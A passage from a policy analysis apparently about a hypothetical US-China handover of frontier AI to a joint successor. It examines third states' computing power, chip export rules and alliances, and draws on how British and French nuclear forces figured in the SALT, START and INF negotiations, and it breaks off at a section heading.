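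China's share of world AI computing capacity is uncertain. Chinese hardware uses more electricity for the same work, so Europe 2031 puts the share at about 11% in gigawatts but only 5% in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also puts Chinese companies' holdings at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Smugglers may have brought in the equivalent of another 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some probably came through Malaysia, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

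A chip's location does not determine who controls it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is outside the United States. The US government could order an American company to shut down a cluster in Norway or Malaysia, so third states control less than the 18% of computing power on their soil.

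Announced projects suggest which third states will matter most. The table compares these projects with the 370 gigawatts (GW) of AI capacity that Europe 2031 forecasts worldwide in 2031. The figures for France, Germany and Norway come from its forecast of about 21 GW for Europe, and the others are sums of gigawatt-scale announcements. Some of these projects will probably fail or shrink.

| Country | Planned AI capacity | Share of forecast world capacity in 2031 |
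|---|---|---|
| France | about 8 GW | 2.1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | 1.4% |
| India | 5 GW | 1.4% |
| South Korea | 4 GW | 1.1% |
| Canada | 3.6 GW | 1.0% |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | 0.9% |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW | 0.7% |
| Germany and Norway | about 2 GW each | 0.5% each |

These shares look small because the forecast total is large. The Emirati plans alone equal a sixth of the roughly 30 GW the whole world had at the start of 2026.

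### How long the United Arab Emirates could carry on without new chips

The United Arab Emirates imports its AI chips. In May 2025 it announced a 5 GW data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building. OpenAI is to use the first gigawatt, of which 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The country also has its own model developers, including the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi that has published the Falcon series of open-weight models since 2023.

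Even a small part of the campus would be enough for a very large training run. An Nvidia Blackwell chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including networking and cooling, so 200 megawatts would supply about 100,000 of them. Running at half their peak speed, they could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, in about six and a half weeks. Mistral trained Large 4 on about 4,000 chips.

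An American company operating a data centre in the UAE could lock out its customers and remove its staff if the two powers asked Washington to cut the country off. The Emirati government could then seize the data centre, but it would need engineers to run the machines. Chips that an Emirati company owned outright would be easier to keep using.

Hardware failures would reduce the stock of chips slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it counted 220 interruptions from faulty processors or their memory in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips a year, or a quarter after three years. The true loss should be smaller, since a restart clears many faults and technicians can take parts from broken machines. Network switches and cooling pumps also wear out, and the UAE might find those harder to replace than a few missing chips.

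A frozen stock would also fall behind the rest of the world. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the world's total stock grew equally fast, the UAE's share would fall to a sixteenth of its starting size after three years.

Without new chips, the UAE could still improve its models, because better training methods get more out of the chips it has. If an AI developer's progress depends on hardware growth multiplied by efficiency growth, then hardware growing 2.5x a year and efficiency growing 3x give a gain of 7.5x a year. Without new chips, the gain is 3x, which is 55% of the usual pace on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. If efficiency grows 6x a year instead, the UAE keeps 66% of the pace it would have with new chips.

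Access to new chips changes how soon an outsider catches up. An outsider that moves at a fraction *r* of its usual pace, while the two parties move at a fraction *s* of theirs, closes a gap of *L* months in *L* ÷ (*r* − *s*) months. Suppose the UAE starts a year behind and the parties stop completely. It catches up in 12 months with new chips and in 18 to 22 without them. If the parties continue at half speed, the UAE without new chips needs at least six years, and more than twenty at the lower efficiency rate. Progress would probably be slower still, because researchers need spare chips for experiments and the leading companies would share less of what they know.

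A chip embargo would therefore protect a handover in which the two powers slowed down. It would do much less to protect one that stopped all progress for more than a year, unless the two powers could also persuade the UAE to stop. Persuasion might be easier than an embargo, because the UAE wants American chips and has already joined American-led groups to get them.

### Pax Silica and China's rival organisation

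The United States organises its suppliers and customers through Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains launched in December 2025. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom) signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to the State Department text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories treat the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as a shared task. They also plan five working groups, on subjects including supply chains and AI security. Participants at the San Francisco meeting discussed what these groups could achieve within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) by the Emirati state news agency, WAM.

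Some states that hold important chokepoints signed the declaration, but two others, Taiwan and the Netherlands, did not. TRT Haber's *ABD ve 9 ülke, yapay zekada tedarik zinciri ve altyapı güvenliği için* nevertheless lists the Netherlands as a member of the initiative. The declaration does not address how far AI should advance. According to VOA (2026), its signatories agreed to work together against theft and smuggling. They could use the same cooperation to enforce a handover only if Washington decided to share control of AI with Beijing, which the group exists partly to counter. When the initiative began, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any country. After the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

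China has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organisation. Business Standard reported that it has 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and that Indonesia has also joined. Beijing offers cheap open-weight models, help with building AI industries and a say in setting standards. AidData, an American research group that tracks development finance, found official Chinese grants or loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries.

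Several governments would like to belong to both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation. Kazakhstan's AI minister visited Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, and three weeks later went to Shanghai to sign the Chinese organisation's founding document. Singapore, a member of Pax Silica, has said it may join the Chinese organisation too. The State Department has warned that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. Kazakhstan was not among the November signatories.

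The rivalry between the United States and China gives smaller countries some bargaining power. Saudi Arabia can buy Nvidia's chips while its AI company, Humain, builds on a Chinese open model. A handover would weaken that position, because the two suppliers of the best AI would become one. Kazakhstan or Indonesia could no longer turn to Beijing after Washington refused them. Such countries have a reason to resist a handover, or at least to demand a place in it, even if they agree the arms race is dangerous.

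### The November rule on chips in foreign data centres

The United States also controls data centres in third states through its export rules. On 16 November 2026, one day after the San Francisco signing, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies renting large amounts of American computing power abroad, which took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to companies from Macau and countries under American arms embargoes.

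The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. A data centre that already has its chips can also come under the rule if it later rents them to a Chinese customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that a supplier must presume a prohibited use if the data centre refuses to give information about its customers.

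The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. Shipments to the UAE need a licence too, unless only preapproved companies take part (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Israeli designers of advanced chips lose the easier treatment that companies from many allied countries can get. The UAE, Singapore and Israel had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before.

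The rule could slow China considerably. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that it extends the American lead by six months. The paper also estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train its best models, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. The main doubt is enforcement, which falls to the Commerce Department, although the Treasury and the National Security Council had the rule written. Critics accuse the department's leadership of delaying an earlier crackdown on diverted chips.

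Under the current rule, an Emirati or French company could still train a large model for itself. A handover could apply the same kind of rule to such companies, since the American government claims authority over American chip technology wherever it goes. The penalty for disobedience is mostly the loss of future chips, though according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Commerce may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. These threats would work on a government that wants to keep buying chips, but would be much weaker against one that had already decided to rely on the chips it owned. Inspectors could enter that government's data centres only with its consent, just as Soviet inspectors needed the consent of the European countries that had hosted American missiles.

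### What third states have asked for

Third states made their clearest joint request so far on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two leaders signed it, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, according to the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries include Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Singapore, the UAE, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa.

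The leaders asked companies to accept compulsory tests before release and independent evaluation of their models. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want United Nations members to consider an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems pass agreed levels of capability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the call is not binding and does not define those levels, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

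The call does not ask for a pause or a slowdown. In an interview with Politico, which Enikos' *AI* summarises in Greek, Stubb said he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He wanted to leave open whether it belonged to the United Nations, so that nobody would reject it for that reason alone. Such a body might suit third states better than a joint successor designed by two powers, because it would give them seats.

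Norway will make the safety of the most advanced AI its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Ministers from the region also adopted a statement that raised concerns about relying on too few providers for critical digital services. In November Norway and Britain agreed to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, military AI and the testing of advanced models, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their officials plan to share knowledge of what the models can do, which would help both countries judge a joint successor's safety without relying on its makers.

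### Four futures for middle powers

A US decision in June 2026 showed third states how easily they could lose access to American AI models. The government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company had announced that it was extending Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries. Washington also stopped OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, and later lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, an October 2026 article by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes the episode. It also considers how middle powers, countries with some influence but far behind the two leaders in AI, should prepare.

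The scenarios depend on how fast the best AI improves and on the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. Fast progress with a large gap produces "Chokepoint World", in which a few American companies have systems that others cannot copy, Washington restricts them, and other countries need something to trade for access. As the names suggest, "Tiered Access" fits slower progress with a large gap, and allies may get different levels of access. "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage" fit a small gap, where a country's success depends mostly on how well it uses widely available AI, and fast progress makes delay more dangerous.

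The Carnegie researchers conclude that a position at a chokepoint is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. A handover could create a version of Chokepoint World with two owners. If the two powers withdrew their best models from the public and kept control of the joint successor to themselves, everyone else would be far behind. ASML's machines or Korean memory would then be among the few things a third state could offer both owners. This conclusion is much more useful to the Netherlands than to Kenya, which signed the September call but has no comparable chokepoint.

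### Whether middle powers can act together

Middle powers may lack the means to build a rival. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told reporters that perhaps only the United States and China can build the largest models. Mistral's trillion-parameter model is evidence against the strong version of this view, and the Emirati campus could soon have enough chips for a much larger run. Still, no middle power has matched the leaders, and pooling resources would not close the gap quickly. Europe 2031 also considers a more ambitious policy that would give Europe 15% of world capacity by 2031, but most of the new data centres would open only in 2030 or 2031.

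Middle powers also want different things. Japan and South Korea depend on American protection, the Gulf states want chips, and Kazakhstan wants investment from both sides. Of the governments with a major chokepoint, the Netherlands signed the September call, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not. Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed both the call and the San Francisco Declaration, so belonging to an American group evidently does not stop a government from asking for rules that Washington rejects.

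Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws against AI companies and threaten their executives with prison. European law can put pressure on companies that sell in Europe, but it would do little to constrain a system that the American and Chinese governments ran themselves. Export licences are quicker than a treaty because they need only a national decision, so a few supplier countries could act without waiting for 20 governments. Some researchers have also drafted a treaty that middle powers could sign among themselves first.

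Retaliation is harder to answer. If the Netherlands acted alone, the United States could withhold parts for ASML's machines, and China could again stop exports that Dutch companies need. If Japan and South Korea joined in, the two powers would risk losing coatings, memory and EUV machines at once, all of which would be hard to replace. The three governments would have to trust one another to hold out, since each could gain by making a separate deal. They have not yet tried anything like this in AI, and South Korea and Japan spent almost four years in a dispute over a few chemicals.

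## British and French submarines in the strategic arms treaties, 1969 to 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki in November 1969. Britain and France did not take part, although Britain already had nuclear missile submarines at sea and France was building its own. Each of Britain's four boats carried 16 Polaris missiles, which Britain bought from the United States and fitted with British warheads. France made its own missiles and warheads, and its first missile submarine entered service in December 1971.

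British and French missiles could reach Soviet cities whatever the United States gave up. A British prime minister or a French president could order an attack without American permission. If the superpowers had agreed on equal forces, the Soviet Union would still have faced British, French and Chinese weapons as well as American ones. The United States faced no similar additional threat, because no Soviet ally had nuclear weapons of its own and Chinese missiles could not yet reach American territory.

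Soviet negotiators at first wanted to define "strategic" arms to include American aircraft in Europe and on carriers. This and other disputes had almost stopped the talks by late 1970, according to the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, a briefing for President Nixon from May 1972. In May 1971 the two governments settled for a treaty on missile defences and a temporary agreement on some offensive weapons. Because the agreement on offensive weapons was temporary, Moscow could set aside the question of the aircraft.

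### The submarine ceilings of 1972

The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev brought the British and French submarines into the bargaining in the spring of 1972, when he met Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. He proposed 62 modern missile submarines for the Soviet Union and the existing 41 for the United States. He justified the difference by pointing out that the United States, Britain and France would have 50 between them, and implied that the Soviet Union would go from 50 to 62 by scrapping old land-based missiles. Kissinger replied that Washington had no right to tell its allies what to do, and that it could accept the numbers but not the reasoning.

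Nixon and Brezhnev signed the five-year Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces its protocol, which sets the submarine ceilings. The figures for land-based missiles come from the briefing for Nixon.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Missile launchers on submarines | 710 | 950 |
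| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |

The real gap at sea was wider, because the United States could exceed its existing 656 submarine launchers only by retiring old land-based missiles, and it had privately told Moscow that it would not build the three extra boats. In practice the Soviet Union could have 21 more submarines and 294 more launchers than the United States. Moscow counted nine allied boats with 144 launchers, so even by its own reasoning the allies accounted for less than half of the gap.

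The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* records that Kissinger gave Soviet officials a different explanation for the 62 on 25 May. He started with the 41 to 43 modern submarines that Washington thought the Soviet Union had. Replacing older submarines would bring the total to 48, and replacing old land-based missiles would bring it to 62. He said it made no difference to Washington how Moscow had arrived at the same figure, and described the Soviet margin as "a compensation for geographic inequality". American submarines could use bases in Scotland and Spain, while Soviet ones had to sail a long way to their patrol areas.

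The two sides still disagreed about how many modern submarines the Soviet Union already had. Moscow said 48, and American officials suspected that the figure included nine boats as compensation for Britain and France. If Washington had accepted that figure, the Soviet Union could have built several new submarines without scrapping anything. The negotiators finally agreed on 740 launchers on nuclear-powered submarines, including old ones, and every launcher above that had to replace an older one. Neither the agreement nor its protocol mentions Britain or France.

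American officials also had a reason unrelated to the allies for accepting unequal numbers. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, the Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones within five years. The United States had no new submarine ready to build. It would probably have accepted a Soviet limit of 62 even if Britain and France had been unarmed, so the allied boats gave Brezhnev an argument for the number but were probably not the reason the United States agreed to it.

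### The Soviet claim to build more

The United States would not include its allies in the agreement, so the Soviet Union addressed them in a unilateral statement, a declaration that one side attaches to a treaty without the other's consent. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, delivered it on 17 May 1972. He said that the United States and its NATO allies could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. If the allies added to the submarines they had in service or under construction at signing, the Soviet Union would have "the right to a corresponding increase in the number of its submarines". He added that the two sides should later deal with American missile submarine bases abroad, which Moscow wanted closed.

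The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied a week later that the United States "does not accept the validity of the considerations in that statement". Both men repeated their positions on the day of the signing. According to the briefing for Nixon, the Americans were partly concerned that the allies would be upset to find themselves included in a bilateral agreement without their knowledge. If the United States had accepted the claim, a British or French decision to build more submarines could also have raised the Soviet ceiling, giving Washington a reason to press its allies not to build them.

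Moscow never had occasion to use the claim. Britain kept its four submarines. France had four in service by the end of 1976 and a fifth under construction, which Moscow had already included in its nine. France's sixth entered service in 1985, eight years after the Interim Agreement expired. In talks with Kissinger after 1972, Brezhnev described the new Soviet submarines as replacements for older weapons, according to a State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*. In June 1979 the Soviet Union declared 950 submarine launchers, the ceiling set in 1972.

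It is therefore impossible to say what the Soviet statement was worth. If France had built ten submarines in the 1970s, Moscow could have built more too and called the increase lawful, but Washington would have called it a violation. The agreement also let either side withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, which would have been legally safer for Moscow.

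### Equal ceilings at Vladivostok

When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in 1972, it asked that any later treaty give the United States equal numbers. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford told Brezhnev that he needed a total of 2,400 for each side to make an agreement politically acceptable at home, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from an early session. Brezhnev agreed. The total covered land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, and 1,320 of them could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets.

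This left no margin to compensate the Soviet Union for British and French forces, and American aircraft in Europe also stayed outside the limits. The British government welcomed the outcome.

Ford gave Brezhnev a concession on submarine bases. He agreed to promise in a letter that American nuclear-armed submarines would stop using Rota, in Spain, after 1983, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the following day. They left in 1979 under a separate treaty with Spain. Brezhnev also rejected a limit of 200 on heavy missiles with multiple warheads, which only the Soviet Union was building. These gains may have made it easier for him to drop the issue of the allied submarines, though he did not present them as a trade.

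### SALT II and the non-circumvention clause

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It kept the ceiling at 2,400 launchers and bombers until 1981, when the limit would fall to 2,250. At the signing the United States declared 2,283 and the Soviet Union 2,504, so the United States would have had to scrap 33 and the Soviet Union 254. The Soviet Union accepted the larger cut without credit for the allied missiles.

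By then, Moscow worried as much about allies and technology transfer as about the number of submarines. The United States could stay within its own ceiling while giving missiles or designs to Britain, which had none. Soviet negotiators wanted an explicit ban on such transfers. Instead they got Article XII, in which each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The full text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), doesn't define circumvention. Article XIII added a promise not to take on international obligations that conflicted with the treaty.

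European governments had feared a stronger restriction. Their worry that the treaty might stop the United States from sharing cruise missile technology with them became public in December 1977, according to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II*. *Beyond Parity*, a history of Europe and SALT under Carter, describes the allies' growing influence on American arms control policy. Eleven days after the signing, Washington assured NATO that the clause would not affect existing cooperation with its allies or prevent them from modernising their weapons.

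In July 1980 Carter agreed to sell Britain Trident missiles, the successor to Polaris. Moscow could have called this circumvention of SALT II, but the treaty was not in force. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter had asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the United States never ratified the treaty. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union said they would observe its limits anyway, and that President Ronald Reagan abandoned that commitment in May 1986. No court or treaty commission had to decide whether Article XII allowed the Trident sale.

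### START I and the British exception

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 31 July 1991, was the first to make both sides cut their strategic arsenals deeply. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles. The treaty's counting rules understated how many warheads bombers could carry.

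In the first of the treaty's 38 agreed statements, the two sides promised not to transfer to third states any weapons that the treaty limited, but they exempted "patterns of cooperation" that already existed at signature. This statement bound both sides, unlike Semenov's 1972 declaration. The US government's commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, notes that both sides recognised only one such pattern, between the United States and Britain. Washington had to notify Moscow of each transfer.

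In December 1989, American negotiators in the START talks gave the Soviet side a formal statement that the United States would sell Britain Trident II missiles and go on supporting them, including storage at Kings Bay in Georgia. Britain could test and deploy them with as many warheads as it chose. This could have created a loophole, because START would limit the number of warheads each side could put on a missile in tests, and the United States might have learned from a British test what it could not try itself. In July 1990 the chief American negotiator promised that any long-range missile launched from American soil would count as American and follow the treaty's rules, while launches from British submarines were a matter for Britain. His Soviet counterpart said that Moscow was satisfied.

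The exception for Britain was significant. Britain planned four Trident submarines with 16 missiles each, and START I counted each American Trident II missile as eight warheads. By that rule, the British missiles would have counted as 512 warheads, about a tenth of what the treaty allowed either superpower on ballistic missiles. France built its own missiles, so it did not need an exception, and nothing in START I affected it.

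### Whether high ceilings made the outsiders tolerable

Moscow may have been patient because the superpowers' arsenals were so large that British and French forces hardly mattered. The table gives rough estimates of total stockpiles, including short-range weapons that these treaties did not cover. The American figures come from totals that the US government has since declassified. Outside estimates of the British stockpile and of the 1991 Soviet stockpile vary widely.

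| Year and agreement | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | Britain and France as a share of the Soviet total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, SALT I | 26,500 | 14,500 | 200–400 | 70 | 2–3% |
| 1974, Vladivostok | 28,500 | 17,400 | 300–500 | 150 | 3–4% |
| 1979, SALT II | 24,100 | 27,900 | 350–500 | 235 | 2–3% |
| 1991, START I | 19,000 | 29,000–35,000 | 300–400 | 540 | 2–3% |

These shares fit the explanation, and so does the timing of the dispute. In 1972 the two sides were bargaining over submarines alone. The nine allied boats equalled 22% of the American fleet, and Moscow pressed hard to have them counted. At Vladivostok the two sides bargained over all strategic launchers and bombers together. The 144 launchers on those nine boats equalled only 6% of the 2,400 ceiling, and Moscow dropped the demand. When negotiations turned to medium-range missiles in the 1980s, the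 allied forces were again large relative to the weapons under discussion, and Moscow raised the issue again.

High ceilings were one of several things that helped Moscow accept treaties that did not limit British and French submarines. SALT limited launchers, so the Soviet Union could add warheads to its missiles without breaking the rules, and its strategic warheads rose from over 2,000 in 1972 to about 10,000 in 1990. SALT also left out land-based missiles with a range of less than 5,500 km, and Moscow had several hundred of these aimed at Western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore counter Britain and France with weapons that SALT did not limit. By 1991 Gorbachev also wanted good relations with the West and lower military spending, which would have made him more flexible whatever the numbers were.

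Even a few dozen British warheads could have destroyed Moscow, whatever the ceiling on American weapons. But high ceilings left the Soviet Union enough missiles to destroy Britain and France in return, even after an American attack. This ability to retaliate may explain why the Soviet Union accepted treaties that left out British and French submarines better than those submarines' small share of warheads does.

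### From high ceilings towards zero

Suppose each superpower keeps *C* warheads, and allies of one side hold another *T*. The allied side then has (*C* + *T*) ÷ *C* times as many as the other. If *T* is 900, roughly the British and French total in 1991, the ratio is 1.15 when *C* is 6,000, START's ceiling. It is 1.3 when *C* is 3,000, 2 when *C* is 900, and 10 when *C* is 100. If *C* is zero, only the allies have nuclear weapons. The ratio rises as the superpowers cut their arsenals, even if the allies build nothing.

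In a bilateral AI handover, the two powers give up their national systems entirely, but transfer the hardware to the joint successor. It is as if Washington and Moscow had pooled their warheads in a single force and Moscow had to trust that force to deter Britain.

China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power and the United States has 72%, so China would reach the dangerous part of the exchange sooner. If both convert their chips at the same rate while a third state keeps 2% of the world total under its own control, China's remaining national hardware would fall below the third state's when the swap is 80% complete, and America's would do so at 97%. If the third state is an American ally, Chinese planners would have good reason to stop well before 80%.

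The outsiders are also larger, relative to the treaty parties, than Britain and France were. Together they have more AI computing power on their soil than China does. No single government controls all of it, but Beijing could not dismiss the outsiders as 2% or 3% of its own strength, as Moscow could with the British and French forces.

START's exception for Britain would also be hard to repeat for AI. The United States could sell Britain a limited number of Trident missiles, store the spares in Georgia and tell Moscow about every transfer. It could not limit or track copies of its best model in the same way once an ally had the weights. Beijing might accept an exemption for existing chip sales, because inspectors can count chips, but it would have much less reason to accept one for weights.

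## British, French and German missiles in the INF negotiations, 1981 to 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The strategic arms treaties, by contrast, left each superpower with thousands of warheads. Britain and France kept all their missiles. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019 and is the closest precedent for a bilateral handover.

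The treaty text in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) gave the two countries three years to destroy the missiles and their launchers. The class included ballistic and cruise missiles but not those on submarines, ships or aircraft, so most British and French nuclear missiles fell outside it. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each side could remove the nuclear warheads first and keep them.

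The Soviet Union had more to destroy, so the negotiators set common ceilings instead of equal cuts. Each side's intermediate-range missiles could carry no more than 200 warheads in total after 29 months, and neither side could have any such missiles after three years. A handover on this pattern would require the United States to convert most of its AI chips before China had to convert many. The two powers' national hardware would then fall at the same moment below that of a third state with 2% of the world total, which would remove China's reason to stop converting earlier than the United States. The United States would dislike going first, though the Soviet Union accepted the larger cut in 1987.

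### The zero option

The dispute began with the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that Moscow began deploying in the mid-1970s. It carried three independently targeted warheads and had a range of about 5,000 km. It could hit almost all of Western Europe but not the United States, and West German leaders feared that an American president might not risk American cities to retaliate for an SS-20 attack. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Europe from late 1983 unless arms talks made them unnecessary. West Germany would take all 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and share the 464 cruise missiles with Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands.

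Reagan made his first offer on 18 November 1981, twelve days before talks opened in Geneva. Under this "zero option", the United States would cancel its planned deployment of intermediate-range missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. According to Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, the West German government had lobbied for the offer because it faced a large peace movement, while hardliners in Washington liked it because they expected Moscow to refuse.

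Moscow refused the zero option, which would have required it to give up hundreds of missiles it already had in exchange for the United States not deploying missiles that public protest might keep out of Europe anyway. The proposal also ignored British and French missiles.

### Andropov's offer to match Britain and France

Soviet leaders had wanted British and French missiles included in the talks from the beginning. In a 1981 record published by the Wilson Center, Leonid Brezhnev's side tells Willy Brandt, the leader of the West German Social Democrats, that negotiations should include them. Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, offered on 21 December to keep in Europe "only as many missiles as are kept there by Britain and France", according to his *Sixtieth Anniversary of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1983). The Soviet Union would match any later reductions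 by the two countries.

Andropov did not say how many missiles that was, but Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* put the number at around 162, down from about 250 SS-20s aimed at Western Europe. That matches the British and French total. Britain had 64 missiles on four submarines, and France had 80 on five submarines and 18 in underground silos. Only the 18 French missiles on land were of the class covered by the Geneva talks.

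The offer would have meant real Soviet cuts. In February 1983 the British government counted 333 SS-20s, two-thirds of them facing west, and about 250 older missiles in the European part of the Soviet Union (Hansard (1983)). By that count, Moscow would have scrapped all the older missiles and between 60 and 90 SS-20s, which agrees with Andropov's description of hundreds of missiles, including "tens" of SS-20s. But the United States would have had to cancel all 572 of its planned missiles.

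The size of the allied forces also depended on whether the two sides counted missiles or warheads. The 162 SS-20s would have carried 486 warheads. Most French missiles carried one warhead, and British missiles carried up to three that could not hit separate targets. In 1983 Soviet officials began to base their argument on warhead counts, and a statement circulated at the United Nations that year put the British and French total at more than 400. In October Andropov lowered his offer to about 140 SS-20s, which would carry about 420 warheads. Negotiators of a handover would face the same problem, since China's share of world AI capacity also depends on the unit used to measure it.

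### Why the West refused

The United States replied that the talks were between two countries and that it could not bargain over weapons belonging to others, much as Kissinger had told Brezhnev in 1972. It also objected to the principle, because a Soviet force equal to the American, British and French forces together would be larger than the American one, and Moscow could have asked for still more to match China.

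West Germany had a more immediate objection, which was that it would have faced 162 SS-20s with no equivalent American missiles on its side. France had not promised to use its missiles in Germany's defence. Britain had assigned its submarines to NATO but could take them back in a national emergency. The British and French governments saw their forces as a last resort and believed they were already about as small as they could usefully be. Both governments wanted to keep their forces independent, according to CVCE's *The Euromissile crisis*, and did not want the United States and the Soviet Union to decide their size.

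Western officials also doubted that Moscow cared much about the British and French missiles. In a planning paper now at the Reagan Library, White House staff predicted that Soviet negotiators would keep comparing the SS-20 with the allied systems. They concluded that Moscow wanted to stop the American deployment altogether. The Soviet offer fits that reading, because it allowed no American missiles. But Moscow had raised the same complaint since 1969, long before anyone planned to deploy the Pershing II, so it was probably sincere as well as useful.

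At least one senior Soviet official was willing to drop the demand that British and French missiles be counted. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze for the United States and Yuli Kvitsinsky for the Soviet Union, privately worked out a package during a walk in the Jura mountains. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, the United States would give up the Pershing II, and the British and French missiles would not count. Both governments rejected the package.

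In 1983 Washington offered several compromises that set equal limits above zero, and Moscow rejected them. The West German parliament confirmed the deployment on 22 November. The first Pershing II parts arrived within hours, and the Soviet delegation left Geneva the next day. Andropov explained the decision on 24 November in a statement reproduced in Issraelyan's *Letter Dated 8 December 1983 Addressed to the Chairman of the Committee* (1983). He blamed the American deployment and did not mention British or French missiles, although the dispute over them had helped to prevent an agreement. But he claimed that the two alliances already had roughly equal medium-range forces in Europe, which was plausible only if he included the allied missiles and aircraft.

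### How the demand disappeared

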